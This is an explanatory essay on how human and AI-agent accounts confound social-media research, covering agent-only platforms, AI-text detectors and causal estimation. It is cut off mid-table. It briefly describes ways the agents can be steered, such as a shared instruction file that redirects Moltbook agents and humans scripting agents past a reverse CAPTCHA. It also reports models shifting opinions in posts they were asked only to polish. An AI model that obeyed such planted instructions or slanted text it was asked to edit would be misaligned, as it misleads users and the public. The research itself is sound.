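# Human–agent mixing as a confound in social-media data, and how far agent-only environments remove it

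## Mixed platforms, agent-only platforms and the problem of attribution

Human–agent mixing is the presence of people and AI agents on one social platform, usually with no label to tell them apart. Researchers use records of posts, replies and follows to study how people argue, form groups and influence each other. Mixing makes those records harder to interpret, because a pattern in them may come from the people, the agents, or their effects on each other. Some researchers have therefore turned to platforms where only agents post, chiefly Chirper.ai, which opened in 2023, and Moltbook, which opened in January 2026.

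Suppose the share of hostile posts on a forum used by both people and agents rises from 4.8% in March to 8% in June (the figures are invented). People may have become more hostile. If agents write a tenth of the posts in both months, and 12% of their posts are hostile, then the hostile share of human posts rose from 4% to about 7.6%. It is also possible that neither group changed, with people still hostile in 4% of their posts and agents in 12%, but that agents now write half of all posts instead of a tenth. A third possibility is that agents are never hostile, but people become hostile when replying to them. As agents grow from a tenth of the posts to half, the hostile share of human posts then rises from 5.3% to 16%, and the agents cause the entire increase even though people write all the hostile posts.

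The monthly totals are identical in all these cases, so counting hostile posts cannot show which of them happened. Correct labels would show whether agents had gone from a tenth of the posts to half, but not why people had become ruder, because either an election or an influx of agents could cause that. The text of a post is a poor substitute for a label. Li, Yang and Zhao (2023), in *Are you in a Masquerade?*, concluded from Chirper data that agents of this kind are well camouflaged individually, though they share some traits as a group.

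### Terms

An *agent* is an account on which a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) writes and sends the posts. The model runs inside software that lets it choose among actions such as replying or following. "Agent" is narrower than "bot", which also covers scripts that post fixed messages on a timer. The *operator* is the person who sets an agent up, writes its description and may tell it what to post. *Account type* means whether a human or an agent produces an account's posts, and *composition* means the share of each type in a population or sample.

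A *mixed platform* is one on which humans and agents both post, usually without reliable labels. An *agent-only environment* is a platform or experiment whose designers intend every posting account to be an agent. The designers may not achieve this, and whether Moltbook's have is disputed.

In causal inference, a *causal effect* is the difference between what happens with a treatment and what would have happened without it. For example, an agent's effect on hostility in a thread is the number of hostile replies the thread collects after the agent joins, minus the number it would have collected if the agent had stayed away. Researchers can't observe both numbers for the same thread, so they have to compare threads that agents joined with threads that no agent joined, and hope that the two sets are otherwise alike.

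A *confound* affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, which makes the association between them misleading. If agents post around the clock and are also ruder than people, posting at night will seem to make accounts rude, even though account type explains both. *Interference* occurs when one account's treatment or behaviour changes another account's outcome. For example, a forum sends half its members a reminder to be civil, and the other half become more civil too because they are replying to politer posts.

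A change in composition like the one on the imaginary forum is a confound only in the loose sense. It distorts the comparison of March with June, but nothing there causes both the calendar month and the hostility, as a strict confound would.

### How Chirper.ai and Moltbook work

One way to avoid mixing people and agents in the data is to study platforms where only agents post. The first was Chirper, which AI enthusiasts launched in April 2023 as a copy of Twitter. According to Li and colleagues, users can only describe an account's personality and attributes. The platform's software controls everything else for as long as the account exists. In May 2023, Chirper's developers told the researchers that every account ran on ChatGPT and that a separate model made the pictures. The site had passed 45,000 accounts by then or soon after.

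Hashemi and Macy (2026) describe the loop in more detail in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*. The user's description of the agent (the "backstory") averages 192 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The agent also has a memory of its own past posts and actions. At each step, the software prompts the model to choose whether to write a post, search the web, look up posts that mention the agent, search other posts by keyword, see what is trending, like or dislike something, reply, follow, or unfollow. The software carries out the choice, and the loop begins again. Because people write much of what is on the web, the web search can expose agents to human writing even though only agents may post on Chirper.

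Hashemi and Macy's data cover 32,000 active agents and 7 million English posts from April 2023 to May 2024. Of these agents, 4,805 never received a backstory, so comparing them with the rest can help show how much the backstory matters. The data describe the platform in roughly its first year, using the language models of that time.

Moltbook works differently because the platform does not run the agents. It is a Reddit-style forum with comments, votes and topical communities called "submolts". *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) dates its launch to 28 January 2026. Agents are supposed to post and vote while humans watch. Most agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that operators install on their own machines and connect to a model such as Claude or Gemini.

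*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents join Moltbook and keep taking part. Moltbook serves plain-text *instruction files* that explain to agents how and when to participate. The operator points the agent at the first file, skill.md. The agent registers through Moltbook's API, the interface that programs use to access the site, and the operator then claims the account by confirming an email address and publishing a post on X. Following skill.md, the agent also adds Moltbook to its *heartbeat*, the OpenClaw timer that wakes it every 30 minutes by default. Each time it wakes, the agent fetches a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follows its instructions to check the feed and perhaps comment or post. Because every agent that follows this routine fetches the same file, an edit to it can shift behaviour across the whole site,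 and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that some edits did.

Agents can post on Moltbook without a person approving each post, but a person can still dictate what they post. Moltbook uses a "reverse CAPTCHA", a puzzle meant to let machines through and keep humans out. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an investigation by a Brazilian business magazine, points out that a human can write a program that has an AI solve the puzzle and then publishes whatever the human likes. It also notes that a "verified" account on Moltbook is one that a human has claimed. Verification therefore ties the account to a person but doesn't show whether an agent produces its posts, which is what a researcher would want to know.

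Published descriptions disagree about whether agents on Moltbook and Chirper have memory. This matters because an agent that forgets everything between sessions can hardly be influenced by what it read last week. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, say that Moltbook's agents have memory and Chirper's do not. Hashemi and Macy say that Chirper's agents do have memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say that Moltbook's have no persistent memory across sessions. Hashemi and Macy are probably right about Chirper, because they explain what the memory holds and what it is for, and the 2023 study of the site also reports that the software refines each account's character over time. There may be no single answer for Moltbook, because what an agent retains depends on the software its operator runs.

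Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported on 10 March that Meta had agreed to buy Moltbook and would take its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta seems to have been interested in the link between agents and their owners. In The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*, the Meta executive Vishal Shah describes a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". He also said that existing users could keep using the platform for the time being.

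Moltbook was still running on 1 October 2026, when Exame collected 24,538 posts dating back to the launch. By then the site reported 2.92 million registered agents, of which humans had claimed 214,000, or 7.3%. Registration has never been a good guide to activity there. Price and colleagues found 15,083 accounts that had posted or commented in the first twelve days, when the platform had already announced more than 1.5 million sign-ups. Their crawl will have missed some accounts, but surely not enough to explain the difference.

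Activity has also become very concentrated, with ten accounts writing 52% of the posts in Exame's sample from June to September, up from 6% in the viral phase. Posts with words about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% of the sample to 1.1%, while posts on the engineering of agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. Exame does not attribute these changes to the acquisition, because the sharper ones came three months after it. "Moltbook data" from February and from September therefore describe different populations, and more than half of a sample from the later months may reflect the settings of ten accounts.

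### Three meanings of "who did this?"

Attributing a post can mean identifying who typed the text, who decided to post it, or what caused the behaviour. The answers can differ for the same post, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to the others.

An account's name and verification can fail to show what wrote its posts. In Moltbook's first days, an account calling itself Grok, after the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, published a tender post about Musk. The account had a confirmation from the real Grok's Twitter account. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a long blog post on the site's first weekend, reports that a person later admitted to having set the whole thing up with "an exploit".

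It is harder to tell who decided to post a comment than whether a model wrote it. Exame found 651 comments in which instructions or drafts had apparently leaked into the published text, some of which began by saying that the user wanted a short and genuine comment. This is decent evidence that a model typed them, but it does not show whether a person asked for each comment or a standing instruction produced many of them. The operator whose agent founded Crustafarianism, Moltbook's lobster-themed religion, said that it happened "while I slept". If so, nobody was approving posts that night, though Astral Codex Ten still suspects that humans helped the religion spread later.

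The cause of an agent's behaviour is a separate question from whether a human wrote or requested its posts. An agent called AI-Noon, whose operator uses it for reminders of Islamic prayer times, began discussing current issues in the style of a Muslim jurist. Even if the model wrote every word and nobody asked for the posts, the prayer reminders would still be the most likely reason why this agent, out of so many, writes like a jurist. Another agent, Eudaemon_0, then took up the idea of *ikhlas*, or sincerity, apparently from AI-Noon, and repeated it widely. An agent's behaviour may therefore result from the job its operator gave it, something another agent wrote, the model's training or an instruction file.

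Astral Codex Ten suggests a test for causes that does not depend on what goes on inside a model. If an agent complains that its human has it working on a tedious cryptocurrency site, the test is whether it really is working on such a site, and whether it would complain less if the project were going better. But a reader of Moltbook sees only the complaint. Price and colleagues accept that one cannot work out the balance between human prompting and agent autonomy from public traces alone, and they make no claims about the provenance or intent of what they study.

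### The claim and its premises

Others go further. In their Moltbook paper, Li and colleagues write that "there are no human users in the interaction loop", and Hashemi and Macy describe Chirper's agents as interacting "without any human interference". Both statements reflect the inference that agent-only environments avoid the confound because, if no human is posting, no human can be the source of a pattern in the posts. This inference needs four premises.

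1. *Every account is an agent.* Chirper comes close to guaranteeing this, because its own software writes everything that appears. Moltbook depends on a puzzle and on the good faith of operators. For someone who only wants to know what text by agents looks like, this premise may be enough.

2. *No human directs it.* An agent that posts what its operator has just told it to post satisfies the first premise and fails this one. Chirper's users write a description and then watch, whereas a Moltbook operator can step in at any moment. Without this premise, a researcher cannot call the behaviour the agents' own.

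3. *Similar behaviour is not merely the product of a shared cause.* A *shared cause* is something common to many agents, such as a model or an instruction file, that makes them behave alike without influencing each other. Chirper's agents all ran on ChatGPT in mid-2023, and Moltbook's are supposed to fetch the same checklist every half hour. A thousand agents that start discussing one topic on one day may have persuaded each other, or they may have read the same line in the same file.

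4. *The result transfers to the setting one cares about.* Usually that setting is a mixed platform. On the imaginary forum, where people lost their temper at agents that were never hostile, a flawless study of the same agents among themselves would have found no hostility at all.

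## When the account type is unknown: errors in measurement

The average of any measure on a mixed platform is a weighted mix of two averages:

platform mean = q × human mean + (1 − q) × agent mean

Suppose humans score 0.40 on some measure of agreeableness, agents score 0.80, and neither group changes. When agents are 10% of the accounts, the platform mean is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.44. If their share rises to 30%, the mean rises to 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.52. A researcher who assumes every account is human would conclude that people had become 18% more agreeable.

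The researcher observes only the platform mean, which depends on three unknowns: the human mean, the agent mean, and q, the share of accounts that are agents. Even when q is known, it can leave a wide range of possible human means. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and agents are 30% of the accounts, a platform mean of 0.52 fits any human mean from 0.31 (every agent scores 1) to 0.74 (every agent scores 0).

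The calculation is much easier when the groups are known. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that the share of web pages containing AI text rose by 21.7 percentage points between December 2021 and August 2026. Because they know which site each page belongs to and how well linked that site is, they can attribute 15.7 of those points to rising AI use within the less well-linked sites, and only 1.4 to such sites making up more of the web.

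Mixing can also hide a change in human behavior. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested whether people had stopped asking each other for advice by comparing monthly posts in 26 advice communities, such as r/legaladvice, with those in 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, where a chatbot is less of a substitute. In the six months after ChatGPT's launch, posting in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby communities, and the confidence interval excluded any fall larger than 3.4%. But AI text could have kept the count steady by replacing posts from people who had left. For the results to be compatible with the 8.3% decline that an earlier study had reported for Reddit, Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that the AI-written share of posts would have to have grown by 5.1 percentage points more in the advice communities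 than in the hobby communities. They needed an AI-text detector to check whether this had happened.

### What a detector can and cannot repair

A detector is a program that scores a text or an account for signs of AI and flags those above some cutoff. Its *sensitivity* is the share of agents that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of humans that it leaves alone. The flagged share is therefore the true agent share times the sensitivity, plus the human share times (1 − specificity). Solving for the true share gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

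true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 14% of accounts, the true share is 0.09 / 0.75, or 12%. Among 1,000 accounts, the counts would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Humans | 44 | 836 | 880 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

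The corrected estimate that 12% of accounts are agents is right, but 44 of the 140 flagged accounts (31%) belong to humans. Humans outnumber agents by more than seven to one here, so even a 5% error rate among them produces many false positives. The correction fixes the estimated share of agents but does not make the individual labels more reliable.

How much detection errors matter depends on whether one is studying people or agents. In the earlier example, the whole population averages 0.448. Removing the flagged accounts brings the average to 0.411, close to the true human mean of 0.40. But the flagged accounts average 0.67, well below the true agent mean of 0.80. A mediocre detector can therefore be good enough for studying people while agents are rare, but quite bad for studying agents. On an agent-only platform, q is zero and the platform mean equals the agent mean, provided that every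 account is an agent.

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, the researcher can recover both true means, because the flagged and unflagged averages give two equations in two unknowns. All of this assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the trait under study. For example, the detector must be no more likely to flag an agreeable human than a disagreeable one.

### Why error rates do not carry over

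The correction is accurate only if both rates are accurate. If the specificity in the example were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the estimated agent share would fall from 12% to under 6%. At 0.86, the estimate would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for all the flags. Researchers usually take these rates from a test set of labelled texts, and the rates can be very different on the material they want to study.

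Visokay and colleagues set the cutoff of an open detector, made by the company Pangram, so that it flagged 1% of the human-written texts in a test set. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when AI text of the present kind hardly existed. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language. These false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. The detector's sensitivity also varied. On fully AI-generated English text, it was 0.899 when the test included material closely related to the detector's training data and 0.725 when it didn't. For other languages, it was 0.363.

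Error rates may also differ between groups of people. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an older detector, built to recognise GPT-2 output, on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by writers who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general. The gap is small, and some of the posts may have been AI-generated. Still, a researcher comparing two communities can mistake a gap like this for a difference in AI use.

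How well a detector works also depends on which model wrote the text and how long the text is. Ibrahim and Zaki had four models write Reddit posts and comments, and tested whether Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model, could separate them from human ones. They report the AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For posts, it ranged from 0.966 with GPT-4o to 0.875 with GLM-5.2, a 2026 model. For comments, it was 0.794 with GPT-4o and as low as 0.552 with another model, so the detector was nearly useless on that model's comments.

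One remedy is to measure the detectors' errors on the platform itself. Visokay and colleagues count any pre-2022 text that the detectors flag as a false positive, and build the resulting error rates into their model. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) does something similar for scientific preprints. Researchers could use old posts in the same way to estimate a detector's specificity on a social platform, as long as people still write roughly as they did then. Estimating its sensitivity requires present-day posts from known agents.

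Ibrahim and Zaki compare average detector scores in 2021–22 with those in 2024–25 instead of labelling individual documents. They subtract the change in the hobby communities from the change in the advice communities, which cancels any constant bias in the detector. They then convert the remaining shift into a share of posts, using the gap in score between each model's text and human text. Depending on the model, the AI-written share grew by 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points more in the advice communities, less than the 5.1 points needed to hide the decline. For three of the four models, however, the confidence interval extends above 5.1, so a hidden decline of that size is unlikely but not quite ruled out by their data. They acknowledge that the method would also fail if the mix of human writers within a group had changed.

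### Detectors that look at behaviour

Text detectors judge documents, so researchers who want to classify accounts have long used bot detectors that also consider profiles, follower counts and activity. Li and colleagues tried two such detectors on Chirper's agents in 2023. They measured each detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bots it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Both detectors did worse on Chirper's agents than on older kinds of bot, with F1 falling from 0.757 to 0.708 for one and from 0.855 to 0.827 for the other.

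That apparently mild decline is hard to interpret because the human accounts in the test came from Twitter and the agents came from Chirper, so the detectors may partly have been telling two websites apart. Li and colleagues also couldn't test detectors that rely on who interacts with whom, because they had no record of Chirper's agents interacting with human accounts. Agent-only platforms provide many accounts of known type, but they don't show what those accounts would look like among people.

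Newer detectors face the same shortage of labels. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) applied a classifier to 100 Twitter accounts from a dataset it was not trained on. Sixteen scored above 0.5 and six above 0.7. The sample had no labels, so the paper could not report an error rate and calls the result suggestive. The estimated share of bots is 16% or 6% depending on the cutoff, and nobody can correct either figure without knowing the classifier's sensitivity and specificity.

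Behavioural detectors create a further problem when the researcher wants to study behaviour, because they select accounts on the outcome being studied. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a detector that treats frequent posting within short intervals and repetitive sequences of actions as signs of a bot. Imagine an extreme version that flags every account posting more than 50 times a day. It would label prolific humans as agents and quiet agents as humans, so every "agent" in the filtered data would post more than 50 times a day and no "human" would, however humans and agents really behave. Real detectors weigh many signals, so the distortion is smaller, but it goes in the same direction. The prevalence correction can't remove it, because it adjusts how many accounts are counted as agents without identifying which ones the detector misclassified.

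Text detectors can bias comparisons of writing style. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) used Fast-DetectGPT on Reddit and found that the flagged text expressed more warmth and gave more status to others, much as AI assistants do. Some of the difference in warmth could come from the detector, because warm, encouraging comments by people may well be more predictable than quarrelsome ones and so more likely to be flagged. This problem is less likely to affect the paper's finding that flagged comments received about as many votes as human ones, since the detector doesn't use votes.

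### People as judges

Researchers could ask people to label posts instead, but people are not good at it. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 participants pairs of Reddit conversations matched for length and topic, one real and one written by a language model, and asked them to pick the human one. Over 1,205 judgements, participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama 3 70B (56%), and longer conversations were not reliably easier. The models had only a minimal instruction to behave like Reddit users. Participants also knew that exactly one conversation in each pair was artificial, an advantage that readers of a real forum don't have.

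An earlier study, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), used a harder task. It gave 1,095 participants two discussion threads with five replies each and asked them to mark the replies by bots, which ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 or Llama 2. Participants correctly identified whether a post came from a human or a bot 42% of the time. The human posters were playing personas assigned by the researchers, which probably made them harder to recognise. The 42% and the 61% come from different tasks, so they aren't evidence that people improved in between.

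There is some evidence that people's errors shift from month to month. On r/RealOrAI, Reddit users vote on whether media is real. According to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), the odds that the community would mistake something real for AI grew by about 16% a month. Its accuracy on AI-generated posts seems to have risen at a similar rate. Users had apparently become more suspicious of everything, which raised their sensitivity but lowered their specificity. A detector trained on such votes is also trained on the mistakes, a problem that Radivojevic and colleagues discuss for bot detection.

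### Estimates of AI text on large platforms

Estimates of the amount of AI text vary widely, partly because studies count different things. La Cava and colleagues examined 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. To avoid false positives, they used a very strict cutoff for labeling text as AI-generated and kept only texts of at least 250 tokens, which left 9 million of 38 million comments. AI-generated comments were rare overall, but they reached 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023 and 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice that July. In r/politics they never exceeded 1.3%. These estimates are deliberately low, and they exclude shorter comments and anything after 2024.

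The most recent figures for social platforms come from Pangram, which sells AI detection. Its browser extension scans the posts that users scroll past. PPC Land reports that users who agreed to share their data supplied 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words, with each post counted once. The Decoder gives these shares of fully AI-generated posts for April to June 2026:

| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
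|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

The blog post *As social networks fill up with AI slop* quotes Pangram's own summary, in which the average flagged share across all the posts was 13.8%. That is just under the flagged share in the worked example, where 31% of the flagged accounts were human. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, puts the false positive rate at about one in 10,000. If so, humans wrote fewer than one in a thousand of the flagged posts.

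Pangram's claim about its own detector deserves some suspicion, but Visokay and colleagues provide a partial check. They ran the commercial detector on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two as AI-generated. They used a later version than the extension did, and they tested web pages rather than social posts. Even so, false alarms are probably not the main weakness of Pangram's figures.

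The sample is a bigger worry because it reflects the feeds of people who chose to install an AI detector. Spero argues that such people mute AI posters, which would make the true share higher than the measured one. But people may also install a detector because their feeds are full of AI text, and then the true share would be lower. The data also describe what people saw, which depends on how each platform ranks posts as well as on who writes them.

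For the web as a whole, two studies used the same archive, Common Crawl, and the same open Pangram model, but reached very different estimates. Pew Research Center (2026) analysed 490,000 English-language pages. Fortune (2026) reports that in Pew's sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship, up from about 2% five years earlier. Visokay and colleagues put the figure for August 2026 at 24% of all pages and 33% of English-only pages. They count AI-edited text and correct for AI text that the detectors miss, whereas Pew reports the share of pages flagged. Pew probably also used a stricter cutoff, since it flagged about 2% of pages from before ChatGPT, which must be mostly false alarms, while the corresponding rate for English-only pages in the other study was 4.5%. Differences in method can therefore produce a threefold gap between estimates for English-language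 pages.

These studies all count texts, so none of them estimates the share of *agents*. A LinkedIn member who pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot produces the same flag as an agent that writes and posts by itself. The results therefore cannot be used for q in the mixture formula if q is a share of accounts.

### People who post AI-drafted text

A person who posts text written by a model is hard to classify as either human or agent, because a model wrote the words but a human decided to post them. Such cases are common. In Pangram's data, 23.9% of articles on X were fully AI-generated and another 22.9% were mixed, meaning that AI had drafted, edited or rewritten text with some human elements.

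Detectors disagree far more about texts that people and language models wrote together than about texts written by only one of them. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with current language models. In the median text, the model had produced 77% of the tokens. The open Pangram model flagged 94.2% of the texts, while Binoculars, which relies on how predictable a text is, flagged 34.1%. On a platform where everyone wrote like this, one detector would label almost everything AI and the other about a third. More accurate detectors wouldn't solve this problem, because texts with mixed authorship have no true binary label.

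A third category, "hybrid", is easy to add to the mixture formula, but it would include both someone who asks for a spelling check and someone who asks for a whole essay. It seems better to record separately who wrote the words and who decided to post them, and to choose between the two according to the research question. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a polite post against rent control, agrees with the result and publishes it. A study of opinions should count him as human, because filtering out his post would remove a real opinion. In a study of politeness, counting him as human would treat the chatbot's polite wording as his own.

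### What labels would establish

An obvious reply is that platforms could solve the problem by labelling accounts. Labels would certainly help, but the main proposals establish different things.

If a rule required operators to declare their agents, those with something to hide would be the least likely to comply. The labelled agents would therefore come disproportionately from candid operators. The unlabelled accounts would still be a mix of humans and agents, though with a higher share of humans than before labelling.

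A provenance mark, such as a watermark that a developer builds into a model's output, would establish that a particular model produced a text. The absence of a mark would be only weak evidence that a person wrote it. Radivojevic and colleagues note that people can switch to a model without a watermark, and that stronger watermarks make the text worse. A mark also would not distinguish an agent's post from one that a person had asked a chatbot to draft.

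A verified-human scheme would show that a real person had passed a check, and perhaps that nobody held two accounts, which would help in counting people. But a verified person can later hand the account to an agent, and Exame pointed out that every verified account on Moltbook has a human behind it by design. Checking for a human each time an account posts and reliably marking AI text would together come closer to showing who sent a post and whether AI wrote it.

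Researchers need labels for only a sample of accounts. If a platform carefully established the account type of a few thousand randomly chosen accounts, researchers could measure a detector's sensitivity and specificity on the population they were studying, and check whether its mistakes were related to the outcome. They would have to repeat this as models changed, and also if the platform began using a detector to enforce its rules, because enforcement can change how people write, and not always as intended. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) proves, in a theoretical model, that introducing a detector can lead some users to use AI when they would otherwise have written for themselves.

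With correct labels and a clear rule for hybrid posts, researchers could calculate separate monthly means for humans and agents. But as on the imaginary forum, they still wouldn't know why either mean had changed.

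## When humans and agents affect each other: errors in causal estimates

Labels aren't enough to explain a change in either mean, because people on a mixed platform read and react to what agents post, and agents read what people post. "Human behaviour" can mean what people do there now, which a researcher with perfect labels could count, or what the same people would do if there were no agents, which nobody observes. The difference between the two is an effect of the agents, and correctly labelling people's posts as "human" doesn't reveal it.

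Suppose an agent writes a civil post on a city forum arguing that cyclists should pay road tax. Nine people reply, most of them annoyed. The forum ranks threads by number of replies, so the thread moves up the page, where people who weren't looking for an argument about cycling see it. Some of them reply too, which keeps the thread near the top, and the next day a few start their own threads. By the end of the week, people have written 60 angry posts. If a researcher then deletes everything written by agents, those 60 posts stay in the data, even though the agent's post led to them.

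It is hard to say how strong each of these steps is on a real platform. Search Engine Journal's *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds* provides some evidence about the last one, from popularity to further exposure. It describes a preprint on the AI-written answers that Reddit gives to search queries. The median comment that these answers quoted or cited was at the 91st percentile for votes in its thread, compared with the 45th for comments they passed over. The study is observational, so popular comments may be chosen because they are better, but they gain more readers either way.

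AI can also influence human posts when people use it to edit them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes an experiment in which researchers asked several language models to improve human-written posts on contested topics. The models shifted the posts' positions even when told to preserve the meaning, and different models tended to shift them the same way, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty. In simulations on network data from X and Facebook, these small shifts accumulated as people read each other's edited posts. This could happen even in a network where every account is correctly labelled "human".

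Comparing communities that agents entered at different speeds can measure the agents' influence only if people in those communities saw different amounts of AI text. In Ibrahim and Zaki's Reddit data, machine-written comments grew no faster in the advice communities than in the hobby communities, and fell by 5.7% relative to them. Comparing the two groups would therefore reveal little about how AI comments affect people, even if AI comments were common in both. Many people also use several communities and may carry habits from one into another.

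### Why randomisation alone is not enough

The usual remedy for confounding is an experiment that treats randomly chosen accounts. Interference between accounts can distort the result even when the randomisation is perfect. *Causal Inference under Network Interference Using a Mixture of Randomized Experiments* (2023) uses the example of a video platform, where people's viewing time depends partly on what their friends share.

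Suppose an experiment gives half of users a new feature that makes each of them watch ten more minutes of video a day. These users also share more videos, which adds four minutes to everyone's viewing. The half with the feature then watches 14 minutes more than before and the other half four minutes more, so the measured effect is ten minutes. If everyone had the feature and the sharing effect doubled, viewing would rise by 18 minutes.

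On a mixed platform, humans and agents may also respond to the treatment in opposite directions. If the treatment makes humans post more and agents post less, the platform average can stay the same while both groups change a lot.

### A method that does without labels

Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026) try to solve both problems at once in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*. They consider a platform that randomly assigns a treatment to accounts over several rounds, without knowing which accounts are human or who influences whom. They want to estimate the total treatment effect on humans (the *estimand*), defined as the average outcome of the human accounts if every account received the treatment in every round, minus their average outcome if no account ever did. Agents also receive the treatment in the first case, so part of the effect on humans may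 come through the agents.

Instead of a label, each account has a prior probability Q of being human, which might come from a detector. If Q is 0.7 for each of a thousand accounts, about 700 should be human, and the method doesn't require knowing which.

An account's outcome in a given round is the sum of a baseline for its type, an effect of its own treatment if it has one, influences from other accounts and random noise. In a large group of accounts the noise averages out. The group's mean outcome then follows this equation, in slightly simplified notation:

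Y(S,t) = [δH·q + δA·(1 − q)] + [τH·q + τA·(1 − q)]·p(S,t) + [α·p(t) + β·Y(t−1) + γ·p(t)·Y(t−1)]

- Y(S,t) is the mean outcome of group S in round t, and Y(t−1) is the mean of the whole platform in the round before.
- q is the average Q in the group, and so its expected share of humans.
- p(S,t) is the share of the group that receives the treatment in round t, and p(t) is the share of the whole platform.
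- δH and δA are the baselines of humans and agents.
- τH and τA are the effects of an account's own treatment on humans and agents.
- α, β and γ measure the influence of other accounts: α through their treatment, β through their earlier behaviour, and γ through the two in combination.

The equation is a recursion because each round's outcomes feed into the next round's. Overman and colleagues estimate the seven coefficients by least squares, choosing the values that best fit the observed group means. They then run the recursion forward twice, once with every account treated and once with none, and set q to 1 to get the outcome for humans. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect.

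### Why groups can replace labels

The third bracket depends only on the platform as a whole, so it is the same for every group in a given round. Groups in the same round can therefore differ only because of their human share and their own treatment.

Suppose that treating a whole group lowers engagement by 0.22 in groups that are 20% human and raises it by 0.32 in groups that are 80% human. The effect rises by 0.54 over 60 percentage points, or 0.09 for every ten. Extrapolating at that rate gives an effect of +0.50 for an all-human group and −0.40 for an all-agent group, without having to classify individual accounts.

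This requires groups with few humans and groups with many, and each kind must include both lightly and heavily treated groups. If groups with more humans always had more treatment, the researcher couldn't separate the effects of the two. Overman and colleagues therefore sort accounts into bins by Q, then group the accounts within each bin by how many rounds of treatment they happened to receive. They never use outcomes to form the groups, since that would select on what they want to measure. They have to estimate the influence of other accounts from changes over time, so the platform must also vary its overall treatment share from round to round.

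The method also assumes that Q is a true probability, that an account's type does not change, and that the effects add up as in the equation. It further assumes that the platform is large and that each account has little influence on any other. A site as concentrated as Moltbook was in its later months would fit this last assumption badly.

Overman and colleagues offer a proof that the estimate converges on the true effect as the number of accounts grows, but two steps in it look doubtful. First, they allow humans and agents to differ in how easily others influence them, yet their equation uses the platform's average susceptibility for every group, whatever its human share. If people are more easily influenced than agents, the equation understates the susceptibility of an all-human group. Second, they require the three influence terms to vary independently over time and infer that no combination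 of them can stay constant, which doesn't follow. With only three rounds, some combination always stays constant, and the fit then can't separate influence from the baseline. The first problem remains however much data is collected, but the second shouldn't matter in a longer experiment with several levels of treatment.

### The simulated dating forum

To test the method, Overman and colleagues built a simulated dating forum with 200 accounts, half of them "human" and half agents. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played all of them. The prompts described the human accounts as generally optimistic and more motivated to take part after something inspiring, "like a success story". They described the agents as jaded about dating and likely to find positive posts naive. The human accounts also ran at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more varied.

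In each round, an account saw four threads and could reply to, like or skip each one. The outcome was its number of replies and likes, from 0 to 4. Threads with more replies were more likely to appear in people's feeds (a thread with 15 replies had four times the weight of a thread with one), so the simulation included the popularity loop from the cycling example. The treatment replaced one of the four threads with a sponsored story about a couple who had met on the platform.

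Each run had 16 rounds. After four warm-up rounds without treatment, 20% of accounts received the treatment in each of the next four rounds, then 50% in each of the following four, and 80% in each of the last four. To find the true effect, Overman and colleagues ran two more copies of the forum from the same warm-up, treating every account in one and none in the other. This is possible only because the accounts are simulated. They repeated the whole procedure ten times with new personas.

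The success story raised human accounts' engagement by 0.505 actions per round and lowered agents' by 0.418, so the average effect over all accounts was only +0.043. The table compares the method with some alternatives. The three priors set the average Q at around 0.7 for humans and 0.3 for agents, 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.9 and 0.1.

| Method | Average estimate (truth: 0.505) | Mean absolute error | Error in final round |
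|---|---|---|---|
| New method, prior 0.7 | 0.605 | 0.101 | +0.062 |
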